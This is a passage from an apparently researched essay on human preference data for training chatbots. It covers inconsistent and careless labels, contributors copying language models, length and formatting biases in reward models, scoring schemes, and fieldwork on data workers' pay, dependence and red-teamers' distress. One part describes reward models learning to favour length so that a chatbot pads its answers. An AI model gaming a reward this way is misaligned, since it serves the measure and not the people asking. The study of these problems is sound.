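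Bayesian truth serum would also be awkward to use for preference labels. Many people would have to judge the same comparison, and each would have to predict how the others would choose as well as make their own choice. Contributors might not understand the formula or believe that honest answers would earn them more. They could also coordinate their answers, since data workers talk to each other online. Mao and colleagues had to revise their experiment after workers began comparing their pay on a discussion forum.

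The method also gives people little reason to think hard about a predictable question. If everyone correctly expects 80% of people to choose the longer answer, the predicted and actual shares are equal and both answers score zero. Honest dissenters therefore no longer lose money, but people who click at random don't lose any either.

A simpler option is to pay a flat hourly wage for opinions and use gold questions only where one answer is wrong regardless of the rater's preferences. For example, if the task is to write an email declining a wedding invitation, a platform could include a pair in which one email declines and the other accepts by mistake. Anyone who reads both emails should notice the error, whichever style they prefer.

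## What audits of feedback data show

A flat hourly wage gives Ana no reason to hide her opinion, but she may not have one. She may read both wedding emails carefully without preferring either, and the platform will still record a choice. Researchers look for such labels by auditing finished datasets, for instance by checking whether people who scored the same answer twice gave it the same score. Auditors usually work with labels that somebody else bought, so they can't tell whether payment caused the bad labels they find.

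### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have put great effort into combining contributors' preferences but very little into checking that those preferences exist. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

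Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types. A non-attitude is a label from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. A measurement artifact comes from faulty measurement, such as a confusing scale or an answer the contributor misread. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if she is still making up her mind.

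Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. In each example below, one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same message.

| Type | The chatbot's reply | Scores out of 100 | Cases of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Greets a user who has said hello | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
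| Measurement artifact | Repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Agrees that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and people with settled views would rarely give scores that far apart. The last column therefore doesn't show that genuine preferences are rare.

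The researchers also had to guess what each person was thinking. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such replies. But they had matched only the message, the reply and the model, not the earlier conversation or the competing replies on the screen, so they may have missed real preferences, such as finding a cheerful greeting fine at the start of a conversation but irritating in the middle.

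### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, the raters all lived in the United States and judged the requests, not a model's answers.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for the pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 22% for the pair about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for the pair about bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

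Ghafouri and colleagues treat these differences as constructed preferences that depend on surface wording. That may be too harsh on the people who rated the reactor requests. The version that mentions ignoring alarms was rated 15 points higher on average, perhaps because many raters thought it was more dangerous. A single researcher had decided which requests were equivalent.

In each of four other pairs, one request was clearly worse, such as a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of these comparisons, people rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points, which is harder to explain as a reasonable difference of opinion.

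Asking people to justify their choices might not reveal which contributors have no real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and their explanations were about as long as usual. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

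The original choices may have been sincere, since someone with a mild preference can easily forget which answer she picked. But a fluent justification is weak evidence that she thought about the choice.

### Removing inconsistent contributors

Ghafouri and colleagues found that unreliable contributors' errors in PluriHarms tended to go in one direction, so they did not cancel out. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of their ratings varied. The less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

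The 13 points are the gap between the two groups, though the paper's abstract describes them as the shift from filtering out inconsistent people. If the groups are equally large, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half as much, or between 6 and 7 points.

The researchers also simulated small panels, because developers often collect only a few labels per item. They repeatedly drew five people and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels contained only consistent people and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, which may combine both counts.

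It is also unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. Suppose one contributor rates every question about computer security at 90, while another rates a question about strong passwords at 5 and a request for ransomware at 95. The first counts as consistent and the second as inconsistent, although the second probably read the questions more carefully. Filtering by this measure could remove people who distinguish between questions on the same topic and keep those who react only to the topic, which would also make the average rating more severe. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

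Their study shows a problem with validity, but it doesn't show that money causes the problem, because they did not vary anyone's pay. They checked whether income and other personal characteristics predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms. Income had practically no effect, so poorer contributors were not noticeably less consistent, but this doesn't show what would happen if a platform changed its rates.

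The four types suggest where pay might matter. Higher wages could prevent some measurement artifacts by persuading people to read more carefully. More time per task might help people weigh the considerations behind a constructed preference. But paying people $60 an hour won't give them a considered view of a chatbot's greeting, and platforms should let contributors say when they have no view to report.

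Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking each person's consistency by repeating 5 to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. However, a contributor who follows the same lazy rule every time can still pass.

### How careless labels change a reward model

A lazy rule can do more damage than random clicking. Suppose that 80% of people who think about two answers prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for A should then be ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 higher than the reward for B. Now let a share s of the labels come from careless people, who choose A with probability q. In a large dataset,

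share choosing A = (1 − s) × 0.80 + s × q

| Contributors | Share choosing A | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% choose at random | 71% | 0.90 |
| 30% always choose B | 56% | 0.24 |
| 40% always choose B | 48% | −0.08 |
| 30% always choose A | 86% | 1.82 |

Random clicking shrinks the gap but can't reverse it unless everyone clicks at random. The lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 21, so the developer needs about twice as many labels to establish with the same confidence that A is more popular.

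Careless people who share a shortcut can reverse the result. Suppose 80% of careful people prefer answer A, but B is longer and careless people always choose the longer answer. B wins once careless people supply more than 37.5% of the labels, and collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result. If only 60% of careful people prefer A, the threshold falls to 16.7%.

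The shortcut also affects every other comparison in which one answer is longer. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward length itself, and the chatbot may then pad its answers even to questions no contributor has seen.

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. In a small model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers. In a larger model, halving the difference took swapping 33%. A random label matches the original half the time, so these figures are equivalent to randomizing about 33% and 65% of the labels.

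The usual quality measure is a model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Its rewards also depended more on answer length as Wu swapped more labels. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which left no information in the labels. So random errors may also lead to a preference for length, even though nobody had used length as a shortcut.

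Errors in close comparisons did the most harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences left most of the signal intact. People may also be least reliable on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. When participants had first called one answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the study excluded these comparisons from its tests.

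### Shortcuts in real preference data

Long and heavily formatted answers win more often, but usually by less than in the example. On Compar:IA, a French government website, members of the public put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used about 127,000 of these votes to estimate how an answer's odds of winning changed when it had more of some feature than the other answer, holding constant the models' identities and the other measured features.

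| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |

Formatting mattered more on Chatbot Arena, a similar voting website. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a system to find recurring differences between answers in seven datasets, then tested which differences predicted people's choices. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, with length held constant.

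An effect of that size would arise if 19% of voters always chose the formatted answer and the rest were indifferent to formatting. That share is well below 37.5%, but it would reverse the result when only 60% of careful people prefer the plainer answer. The 19% is an upper estimate under these assumptions, because some careful voters surely find headings and lists useful.

People on voting websites like these aren't paid to compare answers, so payment can't be the only cause of such patterns. It's harder to say whether payment makes them stronger. Movva and colleagues found different preferences in different datasets. For example, an answer lost 31 points in Chatbot Arena for refusing a request, whereas in HH-RLHF it lost 14 for going along with a violent or illegal one. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, prompts and models, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

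Some datasets show very little preference for length. In the one examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But even a small difference can matter, because reinforcement learning pushes models toward whatever earns a high reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which this training turned a slight preference for length in the data into a much larger one in the model.

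Developers can try to remove a shortcut mathematically. The method in *BA-DPO* (2026) treats contributors' bias towards a feature such as length as a separate term added to their real preference, and subtracts it during training. The developer has to name the feature in advance and be right that it is a bias. An answer may be longer because it is more complete. In one earlier attempt described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted a longer answer.

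The votes alone can't show whether voters use a feature as a shortcut. *compar:IA* (2026), which introduced the French dataset, warns that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting. A vote from such a user looks the same as one from somebody who read everything and liked the layout. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the website's ranking of models for all the features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking was a better guide to the models' abilities. A platform could learn more by adding useless sentences to one answer and checking who still preferred it.

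### How often contributors use a language model

Contributors can also save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. If many of them use the same chatbot, their ratings will reflect that model's preferences. The developer then pays for human judgments but gets model output, which it could have bought directly for much less.

The available estimates mostly concern writing tasks.

| Source | People studied | Method | Result |
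|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk workers summarising abstracts | Estimate based on the work they submitted | 30–40% used a model |
| Simone Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific participants answering open-ended questions | Asking participants | 34% admitted using one |
| Velutharambath and colleagues, 2026 | 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing | Survey of researchers, August 2025 to March 2026 | 44% had noticed it in their data |

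The survey in the last row comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the two earlier estimates. The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't mean that 44% of contributors used a model. It may also miss many cases, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing had noticed contributors using one, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey, some of whom had no crowdsourcing experience, admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

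None of these figures can be applied directly to preference labels. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking on an email, so a chatbot saves more time, and a piece rate makes that time worth more. But copied text is also easier to spot. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 28 mentioned a writing style typical of AI and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. These signs are less useful for preference labels, because a click has no writing style and a fast one may come from a quick reader.

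Precautions such as warnings and disabled copying can reduce the use of models but not eliminate it. Mistakes in detection can also deny honest contributors their pay, for instance when they happen to write formally. Of the same 44 researchers, 17 had rejected workers' submissions and seven had withheld payment, although Velutharambath and colleagues consider most of the available signals of model use unreliable.

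### When the platform suggests an answer

Sometimes the platform itself shows contributors a model's answer and asks them to check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects judgments that have no single correct answer. They recruited 410 people on Prolific to read excerpts from community discussions and mark which themes applied. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from conversations in New York about COVID-19, and the themes included mistrust of vaccines and the influence of family and friends.

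Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list with its source disclosed, or as highlighted answers on the form.

Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. When the suggestions were shown, it chose between 81 and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their work and did no worse on simple checks of understanding. They weren't any faster, perhaps partly because they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions had helped.

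The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the discussions. Without help, the majority identified four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when given a plain list of suggestions.

Some of these changes may be improvements, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a tired reader missed. Schroeder and colleagues can't tell how often that happened, since the labels had no independent answer key. But they show why such labels shouldn't be used to grade the model that made the suggestions. They measured GPT-4's performance by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons.

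These people were not necessarily cutting corners. Contributors can spend more than a minute on each excerpt, sincerely believe they made up their own minds, and still give a developer labels influenced by a model. The experiment did not vary pay, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing whether people on other payment schemes would approve suggestions more quickly.

### Rewarding only what a model could not supply

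A platform that rewards agreement between contributors makes copying more attractive, since two people who copy the same model always agree. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that removes this advantage. The platform first asks a language model to answer the same questions. It then groups the questions by the model's answer and, within each group, calculates

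score = agreement with another contributor on the same question − agreement between answers to different questions

Suppose the model picks A in 100 comparisons. Careful people choose A 90% of the time in half of them and 30% of the time in the other half. Two careful people judging the same comparison agree 82% of the time in the first half and 58% in the second, or 70% overall. If the platform instead matches one person's answer with the other's answer to another of the 100 comparisons, they agree 52% of the time. Each person's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. It is positive because both people know something about these comparisons that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

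Someone who copies the model chooses A every time. She agrees with a careful person 60% of the time, whether they are answering the same question or different ones, so she scores zero. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they also score zero, as does anyone who clicks at random.

Zhang and colleagues tested this scoring method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the real contributors with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Real contributors scored higher than cheats in about 85% of pairings, compared with 70% for the best existing method they tested. On labels for toxic comments, the advantage was small, at 91% compared with 89%.

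These results assume that the original contributors had all worked honestly, which nobody could check. The method works best if the platform uses the same model as the cheats. If the cheats use a different one, their answers may still agree with other people's in ways that the platform's model doesn't account for. The method protects much less against someone who forms her own opinion first and then mixes it with the model's. Since the score depends on people knowing something the model doesn't, it will become less useful as models get better at predicting what people prefer.

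The method doesn't protect unusual opinions any better than gold questions do. Suppose Ana considers every comparison carefully but has the opposite tastes from a typical careful person, choosing A 30% of the time in the first half of the comparisons and 90% in the second. The two agree 34% of the time when they answer the same question and 52% of the time when their answers to different questions are compared. Ana's score is the difference, −0.18, so a platform that paid by this score would pay her less than someone who copied every answer from a chatbot.

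## Fieldwork with data workers: need, dependence and the power to refuse

A contributor whose honest answers score badly can complain, leave, or start giving the answers the platform wants. Her choice depends partly on how much she needs the account. Researchers and journalists have asked data workers directly about this need, which an audit of finished labels can't reveal. Many of these workers labelled images, posts or search results rather than comparing chatbot answers, but they worked on similar terms.

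### Venezuelans during the economic collapse

Prices in Venezuela rose by about 3,000% in 2020, and many people went online to earn US dollars. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada (2022) reports interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelans. He found them mainly by posting in online groups where workers on three platforms exchanged advice. For most of them, the platforms supplied most or all of the household's income. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, had a monthly pension worth about $1, which was not enough to buy half a dozen eggs.

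*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on interviews with 33 Venezuelans who worked for the same three platforms, probably including some of the same people. These workers earned about $20 a week on average and put the minimum wage at about $1 a month. The pay was very low by American standards but very hard to turn down. One worker, Olivia, had diabetes, bought her own insulin and feared catching COVID-19 if she worked outside the house. The platform was her only source of income, and she said she couldn't risk losing it.

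A platform could take that income away without giving a reason. Workers who lost their accounts also lost any earnings they had not yet withdrawn, and the platforms paid out only after a worker had accumulated a minimum of between $5 and $12. Mario told Posada that he had complained one morning about seven or eight hours missing from his pay, and that by evening the platform had removed him from its group. Some workers could still refuse particular tasks. Alcides avoided pornographic images because his younger siblings were at home. He could do so because his platform let people choose their tasks, whereas the other two usually assigned them.

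People who join online groups about a job probably rely on it more than those who try it and leave. But *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recruited 283 Venezuelans through two platforms instead and found similar reliance, with three quarters saying that data work was their main source of income. Both samples consist of people who were still doing the work, so neither shows how many others had refused it or given it up.

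Dependence is less widespread in Europe. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, the researcher Claartje ter Hoeven classed only about 8% of European data workers as completely dependent on the work for their main income. Findings from Venezuela are therefore weak evidence of how freely a Dutch or German contributor agrees to the work.

One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly to make its workforce more diverse and partly because it doubted the quality of their work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes how some workers wrote scripts to get around the quota or disguised their location. The quota might have reduced a selection effect, but it gave people who needed the money a reason to hide where they lived. If they got around the quota, the client received labels from a less diverse group than its records showed.

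Miceli and Posada also studied a company in Buenos Aires that deliberately hired people from poor neighbourhoods. A manager said the company preferred not to hire applicants who seemed to have a chance of a job elsewhere. This is the opposite of Millum and Garnett's suggestion to recruit people with acceptable alternatives. The company paid only the legal minimum wage, equivalent to $1.70 an hour in 2019, but as a regular salary, and all the workers interviewed were satisfied. Nati, who had joined when she and her mother were both out of work, said she now had "a desk, a future". The researchers gained access through the company's management, which may have discouraged complaints, but Nati's reasons are easy to believe. Someone with few alternatives can be glad of a job and still find it hard to refuse what her employer asks.

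### American data workers

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. Only 45% had no other job, so most had other earnings, though not necessarily enough to live on.

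In the survey, 22% of respondents also reported having been homeless at some time because they couldn't afford housing. This doesn't show that data work made them homeless, since they may have taken the job afterwards. The sample also can't establish how common such hardship is among American data workers, because nobody has a list of them from which to draw a random sample.

Workers valued working from home and setting their own hours, especially if they had illnesses, disabilities or children to look after. About a third of respondents had a disability. One woman worked while her daughter played or napped because she couldn't afford childcare. Others liked their colleagues or took pride in becoming good at judging a chatbot's accuracy. Many wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved.

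The same flexibility can make it harder to leave. A person who can work only from home has fewer other jobs to choose from, so losing an account harms her more than it would someone who could take a job in a shop. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former worker on the platform Outlier said her three-month suspension ended only when a friendly manager intervened. She concluded that an automatic system had flagged her account for no good reason.

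### Workers who do their own research

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces, whereas in most studies of data work an outsider chooses the questions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) report in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the project engaged 25 workers between 2023 and 2025, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany. The workers produced 21 works, including reports, comics and documentaries, and kept the rights to them. The project's organisers recruited people they knew from years of working with data workers, and accepted only those already involved in organising.

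Workers may tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell a university researcher or a manager. On the Data Workers' Inquiry website, Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon takes its title from the remark "If I had another job, I would not accept data annotation tasks". Another report there, by Alexis Chávez, describes how Mechanical Turk pays some workers in Amazon gift cards, which makes those workers more dependent on the company. A worker can't pay rent with a gift card, whatever its value.

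Since each researcher chose their own question, nobody can combine the results into an average wage or a rate of dependence. The recruitment rule also excludes contented workers who have never thought of organising and unhappy workers who are too afraid to organise. The project is therefore better suited to identifying problems than to estimating how common they are.

The evidence from Kenya's Data Labelers Association, a workers' organisation, is testimony rather than a study. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, and reported on an event in Nairobi where the association signed up new members. Asia had spent his days labelling pornography and then worked a second job pretending to be an AI companion, exchanging sexual messages with lonely people. The association is asking for better pay and benefits, better mental health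 services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, rather than for protection from tempting wages.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers, recruited through a workers' collective, for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. They found low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic material. Workers who belong to a collective may have more grievances than others, or be more willing to report them.

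Some of the same people appear in several of these sources. Asia and Mophat Okinyi, a co-author of the Kenyan survey, each wrote a piece for the Data Workers' Inquiry. AFP reported that Oskarina Fuentes earned a few cents a task, and she also made an animated film for the Inquiry. Their accounts may all be accurate, but a person who appears in several publications should count as one source.

### Professionals who train AI to do their jobs

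Similar terms now apply to much better-qualified people. Katya's story in 凤凰网 is a Chinese translation from Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and *New York* magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who write or check training data, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so even if all his interviewees had worked there, they would equal only about one in a thousand of that weekly workforce.

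The workers' contracts restricted what they could find out and say. Workers who discovered the client's name could not tell even their colleagues. Some were so afraid of breaking the rules that they invented code names for the projects' code names, calling a project code-named Raven "Poe" after the poet.

They also did not know how long the work would last. Katya was saving for the deposit on a flat when her first project ended. A later one was almost identical, but the tasks were harder and it paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that requirements had grown while time limits and pay had shrunk. In an extract from the English article on the blog Almost Social, a worker asks how long a batch of tasks will last because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not". In an essay featured by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that seven projects on four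 platforms hired and dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

Other professionals are more positive. Nieman Lab interviewed a journalism graduate who earned about $35 an hour on Outlier while looking for a writing job and recommended it to her classmates. A journalist who spoke to the Reuters Institute was pleased that the work used her existing skills. Katya may welcome the money just as much, but a project that ends without warning does less harm to someone who regards the work as temporary.

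In the Communications Workers of America survey, 36% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% thought they were training it to replace other people's. One respondent at Mercor was teaching a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. In Dzieza's article, an Emmy-winning documentary director told a screenwriter that the work was like being handed a shovel to dig his own grave.

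Someone can understand this fully and still have good reason to accept. Suppose that 1,000 copywriters are looking for work and a developer needs 100 of them to train a model, for $5,000 each. Once trained, the model will cost every copywriter $20,000 in lost earnings. A copywriter who refuses loses $20,000, because the developer hires someone else. If she accepts, her net loss is $15,000. Each copywriter is therefore better off accepting, but if all 1,000 refused and the developer could find nobody else, none of them would lose the $20,000.

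The 900 who were not hired lose the full amount without agreeing to anything. Raising the fee to $20,000 would compensate the contributors but not the others. The contributors' consent can still be valid, since people often take jobs that harm their competitors, and customers may benefit from cheaper writing. But asking each contributor for consent is a poor way to decide whether to automate an occupation. A union or a legislature could negotiate on behalf of all 1,000.

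A similar problem arises when people record their own lives as training data. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of first-person video from 923 participants, made specifically for AI. If a developer paid a cleaner to film herself at work so that a robot could learn the job, she might be helping to replace other cleaners as well as herself. Her camera might also record her clients' children, who can't consent and wouldn't be paid. The developer would need the clients' permission as well as hers, however much it paid her.

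### How the pressure affects labels

Workers' accounts support the suspicion that quality checks can teach people to hide their opinions. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan interviewed by Miceli and Posada, had to decide which social media posts were hateful. He said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though as a Latino he read it differently. If he labelled it hateful, the platform would mark his answer wrong. Platforms also compared each worker's answers with the majority's, and workers wrote guides to help each other give the usual answer and avoid bans.

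Such labels may show whether a post fits the client's definition of hate speech, but not what Latin Americans find hateful, even if Latin Americans supplied all of them.

Time limits cause a different problem. A worker at the contractor Telus told the Communications Workers of America that she might have five minutes to check a three-hour video for rule violations, and would earn nothing for any extra time. If she labels such a video harmless, that mostly shows that she found nothing in the parts she saw. Andrew Lauzon, an employee of another contractor, said in an interview quoted in the union's report that people working on Google's AI models were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something, instead of researching it themselves.

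A retail expert Dzieza interviewed had to invent requests that a model couldn't handle. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her requests so that the model would fail, then used another to check whether the result sounded human. The client was paying for her expertise and might have got it if she had still had eight hours for each task.

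Chris, a television writer, also turned off the software, but he used the unpaid time to read the instructions and to finish tasks that ran over the time limit. His work may have been excellent, but his records made it look quicker than it was. If many people do this, managers may conclude that the limits are generous and shorten them further.

Unclear standards make it hard for workers to know what counts as careful work. Only 14% of respondents to the union's survey said their employer had made the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked her answer down. Managers sometimes advised people in her position to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

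None of these sources compares the labels people gave under pressure with those they would have given without it, so they can't show how much accuracy suffered. Laux and colleagues' experiment with photographs of building entrances suggests that clearer instructions would help. According to the interviews, contributors often know when their work is poor but have no safe way to tell the developer.

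### Four threats to voluntary agreement

Olivia says she can't afford to lose her job, and Katya says she doesn't know who she is working for. Both describe limits on their freedom to choose, but these limits need different remedies. The fieldwork suggests four separate threats to voluntary agreement.

| Threat | Example | What a platform could do without lowering pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of alternatives | Olivia has no other income | Little by itself, though it can avoid making people more dependent |
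| Lack of information | Katya doesn't know the client, the purpose or how long the project will last | Explain the purpose and guarantee a minimum amount of work |
| Fear of losing access | Mario loses his place after a complaint | Allow refusals, give reasons for bans and hear appeals |
| Unpaid time already invested | A worker has passed an unpaid test or half finished a task | Pay for tests, training and unfinished tasks |

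Only the first concerns how attractive the offer is. Twenty dollars a week was attractive in Venezuela because the alternative was close to nothing. Paying $2 instead would have made the offer easier to refuse, but Olivia would still have had no other job, and she would have had less money for insulin. Another source of income or free health care would have made her freer, but a platform can't easily provide either.

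Lack of information affects people at any wage. Most of the Venezuelans in Miceli and Posada's study knew little English, yet their contracts, privacy policies and non-disclosure agreements were in English. A translation would have helped them whatever they were paid. Developers may have good commercial reasons to stay anonymous, but they can describe a project's purpose without revealing who is paying for it. Given such a description, Katya could have decided whether she was willing to help automate copywriting. If the developer had also guaranteed two weeks' work, she would have known how much of her deposit she could count on.

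Fear of losing access is more complicated, because a well-paid job is worse to lose. Suppose a contributor is thinking of refusing a task. Her expected loss is

q × (B + (w − a) × H)

where q is the chance that the platform bans her for refusing, B is the money it owes her and would then keep, w is her hourly wage, a is what she could earn elsewhere, and H is the number of hours she would otherwise have worked there. With a 10% chance of a ban, $120 owing, a wage of $60, an alternative at $15 and 40 hours of work ahead, refusing costs her an average of 0.10 × (120 + 45 × 40) = $192.

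Cutting her wage to $15 would remove most of this loss, but only by making the job no better than the alternative. If the platform kept a promise never to ban anyone for refusing a task, q would be zero and she could refuse without losing money while still earning $60. If the platform paid her what it owed even after a ban, that would also remove B. The promise would have to cover less obvious penalties too, such as sending her fewer tasks. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and although most could opt out, 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. One Telus worker was free to opt out but thought she might then have no tasks left.

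Unpaid time can make it hard to stop even when the wage is modest. More than half of the respondents (53%) received no pay for qualifying tests. A former Outlier worker described red-teaming tasks on which people had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Suppose such a task pays $40. At the start, that is $20 an hour, and a contributor who dislikes the material can easily decline. After an hour and fifty minutes, she can still earn the whole $40 in the last ten minutes, or $240 an hour, so it is hardest to stop when she has had the most exposure to the material.

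If the platform paid her $20 an hour, she could stop at any point and keep what she had earned. This would cost the developer more, since it would also have to pay for unsuccessful attempts, but a developer that hears only about successes can't tell whether one attempt in two succeeded or one in two hundred.

Some American data workers have won better terms without giving up pay. In 2023, people who rate Google's search results got their first raise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, according to the Communications Workers of America, workers who write Google's help pages for the contractor Accenture negotiated a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. Thirty days' notice would have given Katya time to look for other work before her next rent was due.

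## Red-teaming and other work with disturbing material

If payment unduly induces anyone in AI data work, it is probably the people who spend months reading about abuse or getting a chatbot to describe it, because the work itself can harm them. Whether it does so depends largely on how harmful the work is and whether they knew that when they accepted it.

### How much harm the work does

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was still little research on red-teamers' mental health, and drew on studies of content moderators, who check posts for social networks and other websites. Pendse (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, calls red-teamers' unmet mental health needs a workplace safety problem. Moderators review material that already exists, but the paper describes how red-teamers have to get the model to produce disturbing material, record how harmful it is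 and start again.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured distress before and after red-teaming. Twenty people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, which have low prestige, spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like them. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with large effect sizes. Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Even so, 14 of the 20 said the session was too short, and participants felt they were protecting others.

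The researchers measured each person's distress before and after the task, so earlier distress can't explain the rise. But they had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from tiredness or from answering questions about discrimination. Because they took the second measurement straight after the task, it doesn't show whether the distress lasted.

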